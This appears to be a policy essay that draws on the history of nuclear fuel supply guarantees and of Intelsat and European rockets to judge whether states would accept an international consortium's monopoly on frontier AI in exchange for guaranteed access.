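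Part-ownership of the Eurodif plant did little for Iran. The plant stood on French soil, operated under French law and used technology that only France held, so a shareholder could not get uranium out of it. Recipient states that held equity in the consortium, as Forethought proposes, would be in a similar position unless the treaty gave them a separate right to the service. Ownership could also be a burden. Italy had committed to buy 23 per cent of Eurodif's output and had to pay for it even after its reactor programme slowed, so a recipient state should be wary of promising to buy a fixed amount of AI for decades.

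### The search for a better guarantee

While these disputes continued, governments tried to agree on general rules. An international study of the fuel cycle between 1977 and 1980 had identified two possible ways to secure supply, a network of suppliers that would cover for one another and an international fuel bank. In June 1980 the IAEA's Board of Governors created a Committee on Assurances of Supply to find ways to make supply more predictable "in accordance with mutually acceptable considerations of non-proliferation". The United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982) reports that about 50 states attended the committee's sessions and agreed to seek decisions by consensus. One working group discussed principles and another discussed emergency supply. By the spring of 1982 the committee saw good prospects of agreeing on a text on principles.

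The committee suspended its work in 1987 without reaching an agreement. According to the IAEA expert group, this and similar efforts failed mainly because governments could not agree which non-proliferation commitments should entitle a state to take part. Suppliers were also reluctant to give up prior consent rights, which let them approve or forbid what a buyer did with their material. Many states without nuclear power refused to accept a partial agreement on emergency supply while the principles remained unsettled. The issue then became less urgent as much of the developed world built fewer reactors than it had planned.

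Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, appointed the expert group in June 2004, after North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT and the discovery of secret supply networks had revived interest in the subject. The group described three levels of guarantee. Enrichment companies could promise to cover for one another, several governments together could back those promises, or the IAEA could guarantee supply to states in good standing. Stockpiles in the suppliers' own countries would leave the fuel with the governments that worried buyers trusted least.

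The group also listed what a buyer might demand before relying on such a guarantee. The buyer would want several suppliers that had consented in advance to transfers and held enough material over which no other government had a veto. It would also want a reserve large enough for emergencies, a price close to the market's, and quick, non-discriminatory release of the fuel. Finally, it would want a neutral process for deciding whether a state that had lost its supplier was in good standing. An AI treaty could meet most of these demands, but it could not offer several suppliers if it created a permanent monopoly.

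### Stockpiles in Russia and Kazakhstan

Two reserves came out of this period. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, offered $50 million towards a fuel bank that the IAEA would own, on condition that governments added $100 million and the Board approved. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* names the investor Warren Buffett as a partner in the pledge. In 2007 Russia proposed a reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, for states that could not buy fuel on the open market for political reasons.

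| | Angarsk reserve | IAEA fuel bank |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Russia | Oskemen, Kazakhstan |
| Board's vote | November 2009: 23 for, 8 against, 3 abstaining | December 2010: 28 for, none against, 6 abstaining |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | 120 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| Fully stocked | November 2010 | December 2019 |
| Owner before release | Russia | The IAEA |
| Cost | Fuel worth about $250 million | $150 million pledged for fuel, construction and running costs to 2036 |
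| Who paid | Russia | NTI and governments |
| Charge to the buyer | Market spot price | The full cost of restocking |

The governments' share came from the United States (about $49 million), the European Union (about €25 million), Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates ($10 million each) and Norway ($5 million). Kazakhstan provided the site and $400,000. A Japanese summary, JAEA's *IAEA 低濃縮ウラン（LEU）バンク*, gives these contributions and the five things that the Director General must confirm before releasing fuel:

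- The state has lost its supply of low-enriched uranium for a power reactor, for reasons that are not commercial.
- It cannot get the material on the market or through an agreement with another state.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and complies with it.
- The IAEA's latest annual safeguards report found that the state had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The Board is not considering any safeguards issue that concerns the state.

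The state may use the uranium only to make fuel for power reactors. It may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's consent.

These rules improve on Tarapur because the conditions are public and the Director General applies them without asking the Board to vote on each request. NTI describes the Director General as a neutral third party, but the Board still has some influence over the result. A state can fail the last condition if a question about it is open before the Board, even if no one has found that it broke a rule. India could not use the bank because it keeps some facilities outside safeguards. Iran's safeguards record has been before the Board for most of the years since 2003. The bank would therefore probably have turned away both countries whose complaints shaped the debate.

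According to Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*, the bank's 90 tonnes is enough to fill the core of one large reactor, or to refuel it three times, and the world had about 440 reactors in 2021. Manufacturers tailor finished fuel to each reactor, so the bank stores uranium hexafluoride, the compound from which they make it, and a buyer would still need a manufacturer willing to turn it into fuel.

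The uranium also has to leave Kazakhstan, which is landlocked, so the IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China. The first delivery to Kazakhstan, from the French company Orano, took more than four weeks and crossed Russia by train. The rest came from Kazatomprom, the Kazakh state company, which had it enriched in Russia. A state whose fuel Russia cut off in a dispute would depend on China to let the shipment through.

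The bank's operator said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024) that no state had asked the bank for fuel by August 2024. The IAEA still describes a full stock of 90 tonnes, and there is no public record of a delivery from Angarsk. The planners expected this, since they designed both reserves as a last resort. But it means nobody knows how quickly the IAEA would decide a contested request, or whether the governments along the route would honour their transit agreements in a crisis.

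Britain offered a cheaper guarantee, the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, which needs no stockpile. The supplier's government promises not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts. A draft IAEA agreement limits the guarantee to NPT parties that meet much the same safeguards conditions. The promise directly addresses what went wrong at Tarapur, although a later parliament could pass a conflicting law, as Congress did in 1978.

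### Why many non-aligned states objected

The expert group and some early supporters of a fuel bank had expected that a state would have to renounce enrichment and accept stricter inspections to qualify for a guarantee from the IAEA. Many developing countries objected, because Article IV already gave them a right to peaceful nuclear technology and they could already buy fuel. They would have been giving up a right permanently in exchange for insurance against an unlikely event. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) also reports that the supply business is concentrated in the nuclear-weapon states and a few close allies, which some other states regard as a distortion of Article IV.

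Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against the Angarsk reserve. A diplomat quoted in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* said the states withholding support feared the reserve could "erode their Article 4 rights", even though the resolution stated that it would not affect those rights. In discussions before the second vote, some members also objected to calling enrichment a "sensitive" technology, because the label might become an excuse for discouraging it.

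The suppliers' main answer was to drop the condition that states forgo their own fuel cycle. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* quotes the plan for the IAEA's bank, which says that a right to receive fuel "shall not require giving up the right" to develop one. The IAEA's staff defended the word "sensitive" by saying that the Board itself had long classified enrichment that way. Corey Hinderstein of NTI argued that a state might acquire the technology innocently and a later government might misuse it. The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, said the bank would protect every state's right to peaceful nuclear energy, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA agrees on establishment of int'l nuclear fuel bank*.

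This removed the opposition, but none of the eight states that had voted against Angarsk voted for the IAEA's bank. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and the other three had left the Board. India, which had abstained on Angarsk, voted for the bank, but it hoped to take part as a supplier.

The bank therefore provides little evidence about whether states would give up enrichment in return for guaranteed access, because its users give up nothing. NTI's Andrew Bieniawski said only that the organisation hoped states would gain enough confidence to decide against building their own enrichment plants. The governments that drafted the bank's terms had to choose between a universal guarantee and one conditional on giving up enrichment, and they chose the former. A permanent AI monopoly would have to make states give up building frontier AI in return for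 access, which is the kind of exchange those governments abandoned.

### What ordinary trade achieved

Most reactor operators never needed a guarantee, because they could buy from several companies. The IAEA's experts gave the example of a Finnish power station that, within two years, bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. In 2004 the world's plants could do about 50 million units of enrichment work a year, while demand was about 38 million. Suppliers with spare capacity competed for customers, and Eurodif alone came to serve almost 100 reactors. In 2010, World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* reported an industry view that every possible supplier refusing a customer was very unlikely, so the Angarsk reserve would probably never be used.

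Buyers cannot rely entirely on the market, because governments must approve exports. The experts accepted that a state with enrichment plants might cut off another to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. Russia had about 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity in 2005, so a break with Moscow would have been serious for its customers. But a buyer that loses one supplier can usually find another, as India did. The experts wanted guarantees that were "commercially competitive, free of monopolies and free of political constraints", and they treated a reserve as a supplement to competition.

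Buyers of reactor fuel also have time to respond when deliveries stop, because operators usually replace part of the core every one to two years and can store spare fuel, so a reactor keeps running for months. One Indian member of parliament said deliveries to Tarapur were delayed by 20 to 104 weeks. The delays made the station harder to run, but the government had time to negotiate and look for another supplier. By contrast, a state loses hosted access to a model as soon as the provider cuts it off.

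## Which states gave up enrichment and which refused

Most states with nuclear power buy their enriched uranium. At the end of 2025, 31 states ran power reactors, and 12 of them had an enrichment plant of some kind. Five of the 12 were nuclear-weapon states under the NPT (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), and two more, India and Pakistan, had built weapons outside the treaty. The other five were Argentina, Brazil, Japan, the Netherlands and Iran. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's plants that June. Germany and North Korea could also enrich uranium but ran no power reactors.

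The other 19 reactor states did not enrich. Canada and Romania had little need to, because their reactors run on natural uranium. The remaining 17 needed enriched fuel and bought it, mainly because buying was cheaper than enriching their own. In 2004 an average reactor used about 86,000 units of enrichment work. At $200 a unit, close to recent prices, that costs $17 million a year, about 5 per cent of what an average reactor would earn from electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. France's replacement for the Eurodif plant cost about €3 billion. A state with a few reactors could never save enough on fuel to pay for such a plant. Menton (2026) points out in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* that buying also avoids suspicion about a state's motives.

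Very few of these buyers have renounced enrichment. American officials call a nuclear cooperation agreement the "gold standard" if the partner gives up both enrichment and reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from spent fuel. Menton counts 26 American cooperation agreements in force, of which only those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan meet this standard, and Taiwan closed its last reactor in 2025. In a 1992 joint declaration with North Korea, South Korea promised to have no enrichment plants, but the North later built its own. Many other buyers need American consent to enrich uranium that the United States has supplied, but this condition leaves them free to enrich uranium from elsewhere.

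The numbers are therefore good evidence that states seldom make their own fuel when several companies compete to sell it, but much weaker evidence that states would sign away the right to make it, because nearly all the buyers kept that right.

### The United Arab Emirates

In a 2008 policy paper, the UAE said it would renounce domestic enrichment and reprocessing and rely on long-term contracts for foreign fuel. Its agreement with the United States, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), made that policy a legal obligation. President Obama told Congress that no American partner had accepted such an obligation before. The agreement took effect on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009).

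The UAE made a firmer promise than the United States did. Under Article 7, the UAE "shall not" possess enrichment plants or carry out related activities on its territory. Under Article 4, the United States promises only to "endeavor" to do what is "necessary and feasible" to keep the fuel coming. If the UAE breaks its promise, the United States may end the agreement on 90 days' notice and demand the return of what it supplied, paying fair market value. The agreement sets no penalty for a failure to deliver fuel.

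The agreement runs for 30 years, but the ban on enrichment in Article 7 continues for as long as certain American-supplied material or equipment remains in the country. The promise of fuel in Article 4 has no such extension, so the ban could outlast it. A government signing an AI treaty should check whether its own obligations could outlast its guaranteed access to AI.

The UAE accepted these terms partly because it did not depend on the American promise. It bought its four reactors from South Korea, and in 2012 its nuclear company signed fuel contracts with six suppliers, including Russian and French ones. It also had no enrichment programme to close. In a 2009 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, American officials testified that the UAE had concluded it did not need its own fuel cycle to benefit fully from nuclear energy.

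The UAE also needed to repair its reputation. According to a sceptical account from the Washington Institute, Pakistan had bought nuclear-weapon parts through the UAE for a quarter of a century, until 2004. Renouncing enrichment was a way to reassure Washington without giving up much. Article 12 also preserves the UAE's rights under the NPT, so the government could tell its public that it still had the right to enrich and had chosen not to use it.

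### Iran

Iran enriched uranium even though it had a foreign fuel supplier for its only nuclear power station. Russia completed the reactor at Bushehr, supplies its fuel and takes back the spent fuel. The first fuel arrived in December 2007 after a delay that Russia blamed on late payments, although many diplomats suspected that Russia was using the delay to press Iran over enrichment.

By then Iran had turned down two offers much like the ones an AI consortium might make. In 2005 Russia proposed a joint company that would enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil. In June 2006 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany offered legally binding fuel guarantees and a reserve of up to five years' supply if Iran suspended enrichment, which it refused to do.

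After the Eurodif dispute, Iran had some reason to distrust foreign suppliers, but its enrichment programme did little to secure its fuel supply. The 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran enrich with about 5,000 early centrifuges, which could do roughly a twentieth of the enrichment the Bushehr reactor needed. From 2021 Iran enriched some uranium to 60 per cent, although Bushehr's fuel is enriched to less than 5 per cent. That is hard to explain unless Iran wanted to keep a weapons option or have something to bargain with.

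Equal treatment also mattered to Iran, which has long objected to restrictions that other states without nuclear weapons do not face, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The United States had also left the 2015 agreement in 2018 while Iran was complying, which made any new promise less valuable.

The bombing of 2025 and another war in 2026 did not settle the dispute over Iran's enrichment. In July 2026, *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (de Guzman, 2026) reported that Washington was still pressing Iran to give up its enriched uranium. By September, according to the Arms Control Association, President Trump had suggested that he wanted Iran to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years. The United States was seeking a long pause even from a country it had bombed, while an AI monopoly would require other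 states to stop building frontier AI permanently. The Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins 'Plan C' for nonproliferation* predicted that Iran's nuclear expertise would survive the war.

### Brazil and Japan

In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders for enrichment, which left fuel for Brazil's planned reactors in doubt. The next year Brazil agreed to buy reactors and enrichment technology from West Germany. The German process proved impractical, but Brazil's navy secretly developed centrifuges, partly to fuel a future submarine. The government announced the navy's success in 1987.

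Brazil opened a commercial enrichment plant at Resende in 2006, long after buying fuel had become easy. The plant meets only part of the demand from the country's two reactors, and Brazil imports the rest. National pride, plans for a nuclear-powered submarine and a wish not to depend on foreign suppliers explain the plant better than cost does. Brazil's military governments may also have wanted the option of building nuclear weapons while they competed with Argentina, but in 1991 the two countries agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

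Japan had the best case for enriching to secure its supply, because it imports almost all of its energy and the oil crises of the 1970s hurt it badly. Its plant at Rokkasho has been enriching uranium since 1992 but has never met most of the country's needs, and Japanese companies buy the rest abroad. Japan has kept the plant as insurance, although enriching there costs more than buying abroad.

Japan may also have kept enrichment to preserve its ability to make nuclear weapons. A Foreign Ministry policy paper of 1969 advised the country to keep the economic and technical potential to make them while going without them. Japan has never built one and relies on the United States for nuclear protection. The United States has also given advance consent for Japan to reprocess spent fuel from its civilian reactors, a privilege South Korea has wanted for years.

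### South Korea

Of the countries that buy enriched fuel, South Korea is the one where enrichment would make the most economic sense. At the average rate of use, its roughly two dozen reactors need about 2 million units of enrichment work a year, worth about $400 million. That is enough to keep a commercial plant busy, but South Korea did not build one because of both price and American opposition.

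South Korea sought advance consent to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel when negotiating its 2015 agreement with the United States but could not get it, according to Kim (2026), in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean*. Instead, the agreement lets a joint commission approve enrichment to below 20 per cent. In November 2025 the United States dropped its long opposition to South Korea using that option. The change was part of a bargain that also included $350 billion of South Korean investment, tariff concessions and American support for nuclear-powered submarines.

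A year later South Korea had gained little from the deal. Ji (2026) reported in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* on 8 November that the security talks, which include the nuclear issues, had effectively stalled since a first meeting in early June. The president's security office acknowledged that delays in the investment projects were holding up the talks, although neither part of the deal legally depended on the other. The Democrats had also just won control of Congress, which could make it harder for the United States to deliver its side.

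South Korea had also not secured American fuel for the submarines, although it had approved a plan to start the project in 2027 and deploy the first submarine in the late 2030s, according to *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026). It wants a separate military agreement to obtain the fuel. *여야, 핵잠 열쇠 쥔 美민주당 설득 나선다* (송, 2026) reported on 18 November that the fuel negotiations were still at a standstill. States that receive AI from the consortium would face the same danger if its members could delay access to win concessions on trade or investment.

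Security of supply is a serious reason for South Korea to want its own enrichment plant, as it has bought some of its enriched uranium from Russia. The United States wants to be an alternative supplier, but its enrichment capacity is small and its law will bar Russian fuel imports after 2028. An American official in Seoul told reporters in October that Washington had invested about $3 billion in enrichment to supply reactors at home and abroad (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). This investment may eventually weaken South Korea's case for its own plant.

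A guarantee of access would not remove the complaint about unequal treatment. After the United States offered Saudi Arabia a route to enrichment in July 2026, The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) demanded comparable rights for South Korea, which has decades of experience with reactors. Some South Koreans also want the option of building nuclear weapons because North Korea has them. South Korea had a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, which it ended under American pressure.

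### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia plans to build two power reactors but has none yet, so it has no fuel supply to protect. In 2023 its energy minister said the country intended to develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle" and to export fuel as well as use it. An international survey has judged some of its uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that foreign plants already make enough fuel for Saudi Arabia's future reactors.

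For more than a decade, Saudi Arabia refused to give up enrichment in its negotiations with the United States, and in July 2026 it signed an agreement without giving it up. The two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes sense. If they then agree in writing, a plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, and to 20 per cent after another study. Enriching to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, the usual grade for weapons.

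News reports suggest that American staff might run the plant as a "black box", keeping its technology from Saudi engineers. The Arms Control Association warns that knowledge could still leak, or that the Saudi government could seize the plant after a quarrel. If the study rejects enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, as cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026).

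The day after the Energy Department announced the agreement, President Trump said it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition. On 3 December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that the agreement would take effect later that month but said the next Congress could make it hard to carry out.

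Saudi Arabia seems to care more about equality with Iran and having a weapons option than about fuel, and a better fuel guarantee would not address a fear of Iran. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* suggests that the United States may be supporting a Saudi strategy to prepare for that choice. There is no evidence of a Saudi weapons programme, and the government says its plans are peaceful.

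### The clause that reopens the UAE's terms

In 2009 the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those it gave any other state without nuclear weapons in the Middle East. If one of those states gets better terms, the UAE can ask to renegotiate. The ban on enrichment does not lapse automatically, because Article 14 requires mutual consent for any change to the agreement.

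Once the Saudi agreement takes effect, the UAE will have a strong argument for using this clause. Washington could reply that Saudi Arabia has won only a study and still needs written American consent to enrich under the agreement. Even so, the UAE, which accepted the ban on enrichment, would be asking for something Saudi Arabia got by refusing it.

Early signatories to an AI treaty would face the same risk. Suppose 100 states give up building frontier AI, and ten years later the consortium lets one large state train its own models to keep it from leaving. Without an equal-terms clause, the first 100 would have done worse by signing early, so a careful government would wait. The clause would let each of them demand the same permission, but a single exception could then end the monopoly.

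The clause would give the consortium a good reason to refuse exceptions, but the ban would last only as long as the consortium could refuse every powerful state. If one state did get an exception, the clause could give the other recipients more money or compute instead of permission to build. That would protect the monopoly better, but leave the recipients less equal than the clause was meant to make them.

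### Comparing the motives

The table gives a rough judgement of what each motive contributed. Governments rarely state their reasons in full, least of all about weapons.

| State | Cost | Security of supply | Prestige | Equality with others | Weapons option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Favoured buying | Several suppliers met the need | Gained standing by renouncing | Sought it through the clause | Gave it up |
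| Iran | Favoured buying | A real grievance, but its plants did little for it | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Brazil | Favoured buying | Strong in the 1970s, weaker later | Strong | Rivalry with Argentina at first | Possible at first, weak now |
| Japan | Favoured buying | Strong | Some | Weak | Some |
| South Korea | Might support a plant | Strong | Some | Strong, towards Japan and now Saudi Arabia | Some, because of North Korea |
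| Saudi Arabia | Favours buying | Weak | Some | Strong, towards Iran | Strong |

Reliable fuel was enough for states that wanted only electricity. It mattered less to states that wanted status, equality or a weapons option, since a fuel contract provides none of these. Japan and Brazil show that a state can pay extra for some independence without meeting all its own fuel needs. No state has closed a working enrichment plant in exchange for a promise of fuel, so the UAE's decision to forgo enrichment is weak evidence of what a state that has already invested in building would do.

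American protection and pressure also produced some of the restraint that might be credited to fuel guarantees. South Korea and Japan could leave their weapons options unused partly because the United States promised to defend them. An AI consortium that wanted similar restraint might have to offer military protection as well as access, at least to states with powerful rivals.

### How fuel differs from frontier AI

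Uranium enriched to a given level is the same whether it comes from France or Russia, so a buyer can check what it has received and compare prices. But frontier models differ in what they can do and in the limits their makers set. With only one seller, a recipient state could not compare the model or its price with a competitor's.

The more important difference between enrichment and frontier AI is their value. Enrichment accounts for only about 5 per cent of the value of a reactor's electricity, and a reactor works just as well on imported fuel. A buyer that receives what it ordered therefore loses very little by not owning a plant. A state that rents frontier AI could lose far more, even if the consortium fully kept its promise of access. The consortium's members might use new models first in research, business and defence, collect most of the profits and shape the models around their own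 needs.

The nuclear comparison partly holds. Most states could not afford to build frontier AI today, just as most could not justify an enrichment plant, so they might gladly give up building it in return for access, since they were not going to build it anyway. The offer would appeal less to the few states that could build it, and their number would grow as the compute needed for a given capability fell.

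## Satellite services: shared access and the rivals built anyway

Satellites give a better idea of how those few capable states might behave. From the 1960s the United States, alone or with partners, offered much of the world international satellite communications, launches for other countries' satellites, and the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose signals let a receiver calculate its position. Each service was useful to armed forces as well as businesses, and the United States started well ahead of its allies in all three. European governments built rivals to all of them anyway, even GPS, which was free.

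### What Intelsat offered its members

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President Kennedy announced plans for a global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US government wanted a propaganda victory and influence in developing countries, and expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private system serving only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company, to set up the system with other nations. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated the best terms they could.

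The result was Intelsat, which the United States, Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in August 1964. Its founding treaty and a companion contract, printed in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member a percentage that determined its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. COMSAT, which represented the United States, had 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Later members could hold at most 17 per cent between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room. New members could therefore push the American share no lower than

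61.0 × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 50.6 per cent.

Forethought gives slightly lower figures, 60.1 per cent at the start and a floor of 50.5.

COMSAT also managed the system, but it could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and the price of the service, required the largest member's votes plus another 12.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so the United States needed some European support. After 60 days of disagreement on certain urgent matters, such as a particular contract or launch, 8.5 extra votes were enough, so the United States could go ahead without Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought.

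Members could use the satellites through their own ground stations. They paid a charge that covered Intelsat's costs and a return on capital, which went to members in proportion to their shares. Intelsat was also supposed to distribute manufacturing contracts in proportion to those shares, but only among bids that matched in quality, price and timing, and American companies usually had the best bids. By the early 1970s the United States supplied 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital, while American companies received 92 per cent of its spending.

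Forethought lists free access to inventions and technical data among the benefits of Intelsat membership. Under the contract, members could use the inventions without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for Intelsat's own system, and rocket technology was excluded. An AI consortium could share research with its members on similar terms, but their engineers would keep the knowledge even if they were barred from using it elsewhere.

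The service was a success. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. COMSAT (1978) reported that membership had grown from 11 countries to more than 100.

### The terms of 1973

The founders had agreed in 1964 to negotiate a permanent treaty later. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted a weak position at first, hoping for a stronger one within a few years. The United States wanted control over the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and was willing to have less influence afterwards.

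The new treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), took effect in February 1973 and included major concessions by the United States. No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board, however heavily it used the system. COMSAT had to hand over management within six years. Each state had one vote in a new assembly, but the board kept control of operations.

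Article V required Intelsat to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service. Users in non-member countries could also buy capacity at that rate, so a state could have the service without joining or promising anything. A member could leave on three months' notice.

The treaty still referred to "a single global commercial telecommunications satellite system", but Article XIV set out how a member could build a separate one.

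| Purpose of the separate system | What the member had to do first |
|---|---|
| Domestic telephone and television | Consult the board about radio interference |
| International telephone and television | Consult the assembly about interference, "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, and direct links between members |
| Specialised services, such as navigation or weather | Consult the assembly about interference |
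| National security | Nothing |

Intelsat had six months to reply, and its findings were only recommendations. A member that had consulted properly could go ahead against Intelsat's advice.

### American rockets and the Symphonie satellites

The preamble to the 1964 treaty stated the aim of a single system, but no article forbade a member to build another. Forethought, however, says the interim agreements disallowed separate regional systems before 1973. The United States protected Intelsat mainly through its control of rockets and satellite technology.

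President Johnson approved this policy in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965). Under the 1967 revision, the United States could refuse to supply important satellite technology, or to launch a satellite, if the buyer's plans were inconsistent with the single global system. Officials could investigate those plans instead of accepting the buyer's word. The United States allowed itself separate satellites for special government needs, or whenever the president judged that the national interest required them. It also encouraged selected allies to use its military satellites instead of developing their own.

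Washington was willing to support some European rockets. *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)* (Rostow 1966) set out an offer to help ELDO, which was developing a rocket jointly. Officials hoped that a civilian project under international control would draw money and engineers away from national missile programmes, particularly the French one. The offer was subject to existing limits on communications satellites and missile technology.

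France and West Germany tested the policy with Symphonie, a pair of experimental communications satellites. In 1968 they asked NASA to launch the satellites for a fee. NASA agreed on condition that both sides treated the satellites as experimental, and it asked that any later use follow Intelsat's rules. The project's directors concluded that the United States would not launch an operational European system.

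The wider American promise then changed. In October 1970 the State Department told European negotiators that the United States would launch a regional satellite unless Intelsat's members made a finding against it. The Europeans understood this to mean a two-thirds vote against. Four months later, after pressure from COMSAT and the American aerospace industry, the State Department said that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. Intelsat had 77 members, so if all of them voted, Europe would now need 52 votes instead of 26. This matters for drafting an AI treaty because Europe's access to a launch could depend on which side had to find the majority.

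Europe's own rocket, Europa II, failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union was willing to launch Symphonie, but not before 1976. France and West Germany therefore accepted the American conditions in June 1974, and NASA launched the satellites that December and in August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* says the contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses, which ended the hope of competing with Intelsat.

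By then Europe had already decided to build another rocket. On 31 July 1973, ten governments approved the launcher later named Ariane. According to the French space agency, CNES (2014), they wanted Europe to be able to reach space independently. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, by the rocket's maker, ArianeGroup, traces the decision to a "draconian non-compete clause" in the American offer to launch Symphonie. André Lebeau, a former president of CNES, has argued that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the United States had sold the launches without special conditions.

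The manufacturer's version omits that France had wanted independence from American technology for years, while Britain thought buying American rockets was cheaper and West Germany had become less keen on a European one. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes the 1973 decision as a bargain in which France got its rocket, West Germany a leading role in the American Spacelab project, and Britain a satellite for communicating with ships. The conditions on Symphonie probably helped France persuade its reluctant partners, but they did not create the French ambition.

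European governments were also prepared to pay for independence. In 1971 they agreed to prefer European launchers costing up to 25 per cent more than comparable foreign ones, and to pay even more if the United States refused to launch. Ariane first flew in December 1979, and by the mid-1990s it had most of the world's commercial launch business. The United States had restricted launches to try to protect another service, and this helped create a strong competitor in launches as well.

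### Why Intelsat's monopoly did not last

Forethought treats Intelsat as proof that governments can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. Intelsat reached global coverage in five years and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, founded in 1971, stayed small. Forethought argues that both the United States and its allies did better than if the United States had acted alone, and that a small group of founders with weighted votes made quick agreement possible.

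This is a reasonable view of the early years, and it supports an interim proposal like Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI". Forethought does not study in detail the later decades, which matter most for a permanent monopoly. The founders also agreed quickly because they had put off the hardest questions until 1969. A treaty that fixes the terms permanently cannot put them off in this way, because a weak state has no later negotiation to look forward to.

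Intelsat's position also depended on American control of launches. Until Ariane flew, a Western country that wanted to launch a large communications satellite needed an American rocket. In 1983 Ariane launched the first satellite of Eutelsat, the European regional system. A consortium's monopoly on frontier AI would similarly depend on its control of advanced chips, and a state that developed its own chip supply would weaken both.

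The United States then stopped supporting the single system it had founded. Several American companies applied in 1983 and 1984 to run international satellites. Reagan (1984) determined on 28 November that separate systems were "required in the national interest". At first, American regulators let the companies sell only private networks and kept them out of the public telephone system to protect Intelsat's main business. By then the American share of the votes had fallen to 24 per cent, according to Goodale, in *The New Cable-TV Act*, so the United States had less control over Intelsat to lose.

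Intelsat faced growing competition from domestic satellites in countries such as Indonesia, from a regional system in the Arab states, and from fibre-optic cables, which took most of the telephone traffic between major cities in the 1990s. It had to cut its prices in rich countries to keep customers there, and the equal-rate rule required it to cut them in poor countries too. Poor countries therefore benefited from competition that they could not have attracted themselves. Richer members had less reason to support this arrangement, especially after the Cold War ended and the United States no longer needed to compete with Moscow for influence.

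The new satellite companies complained that Intelsat's status as an intergovernmental body gave it unfair advantages, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditor. Intelsat's own managers wanted to make business decisions faster. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) records that the organisation transferred its satellites and financial assets to a private company in July 2001.

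Governments kept a small body, ITSO, to make sure the company continued to cover the whole world, serve customers who depended on it and offer access without discrimination. But the company now held the satellites and the licences. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) describes a treaty amendment to protect member states' interest in the radio frequencies and orbital positions if the company gives them up, misuses them or goes bankrupt. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020, and its competitor SES bought it in 2025. An AI treaty should specify who would have to give states access if the consortium sold its models to a company, and who would get the weights and chips if that company failed.

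### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

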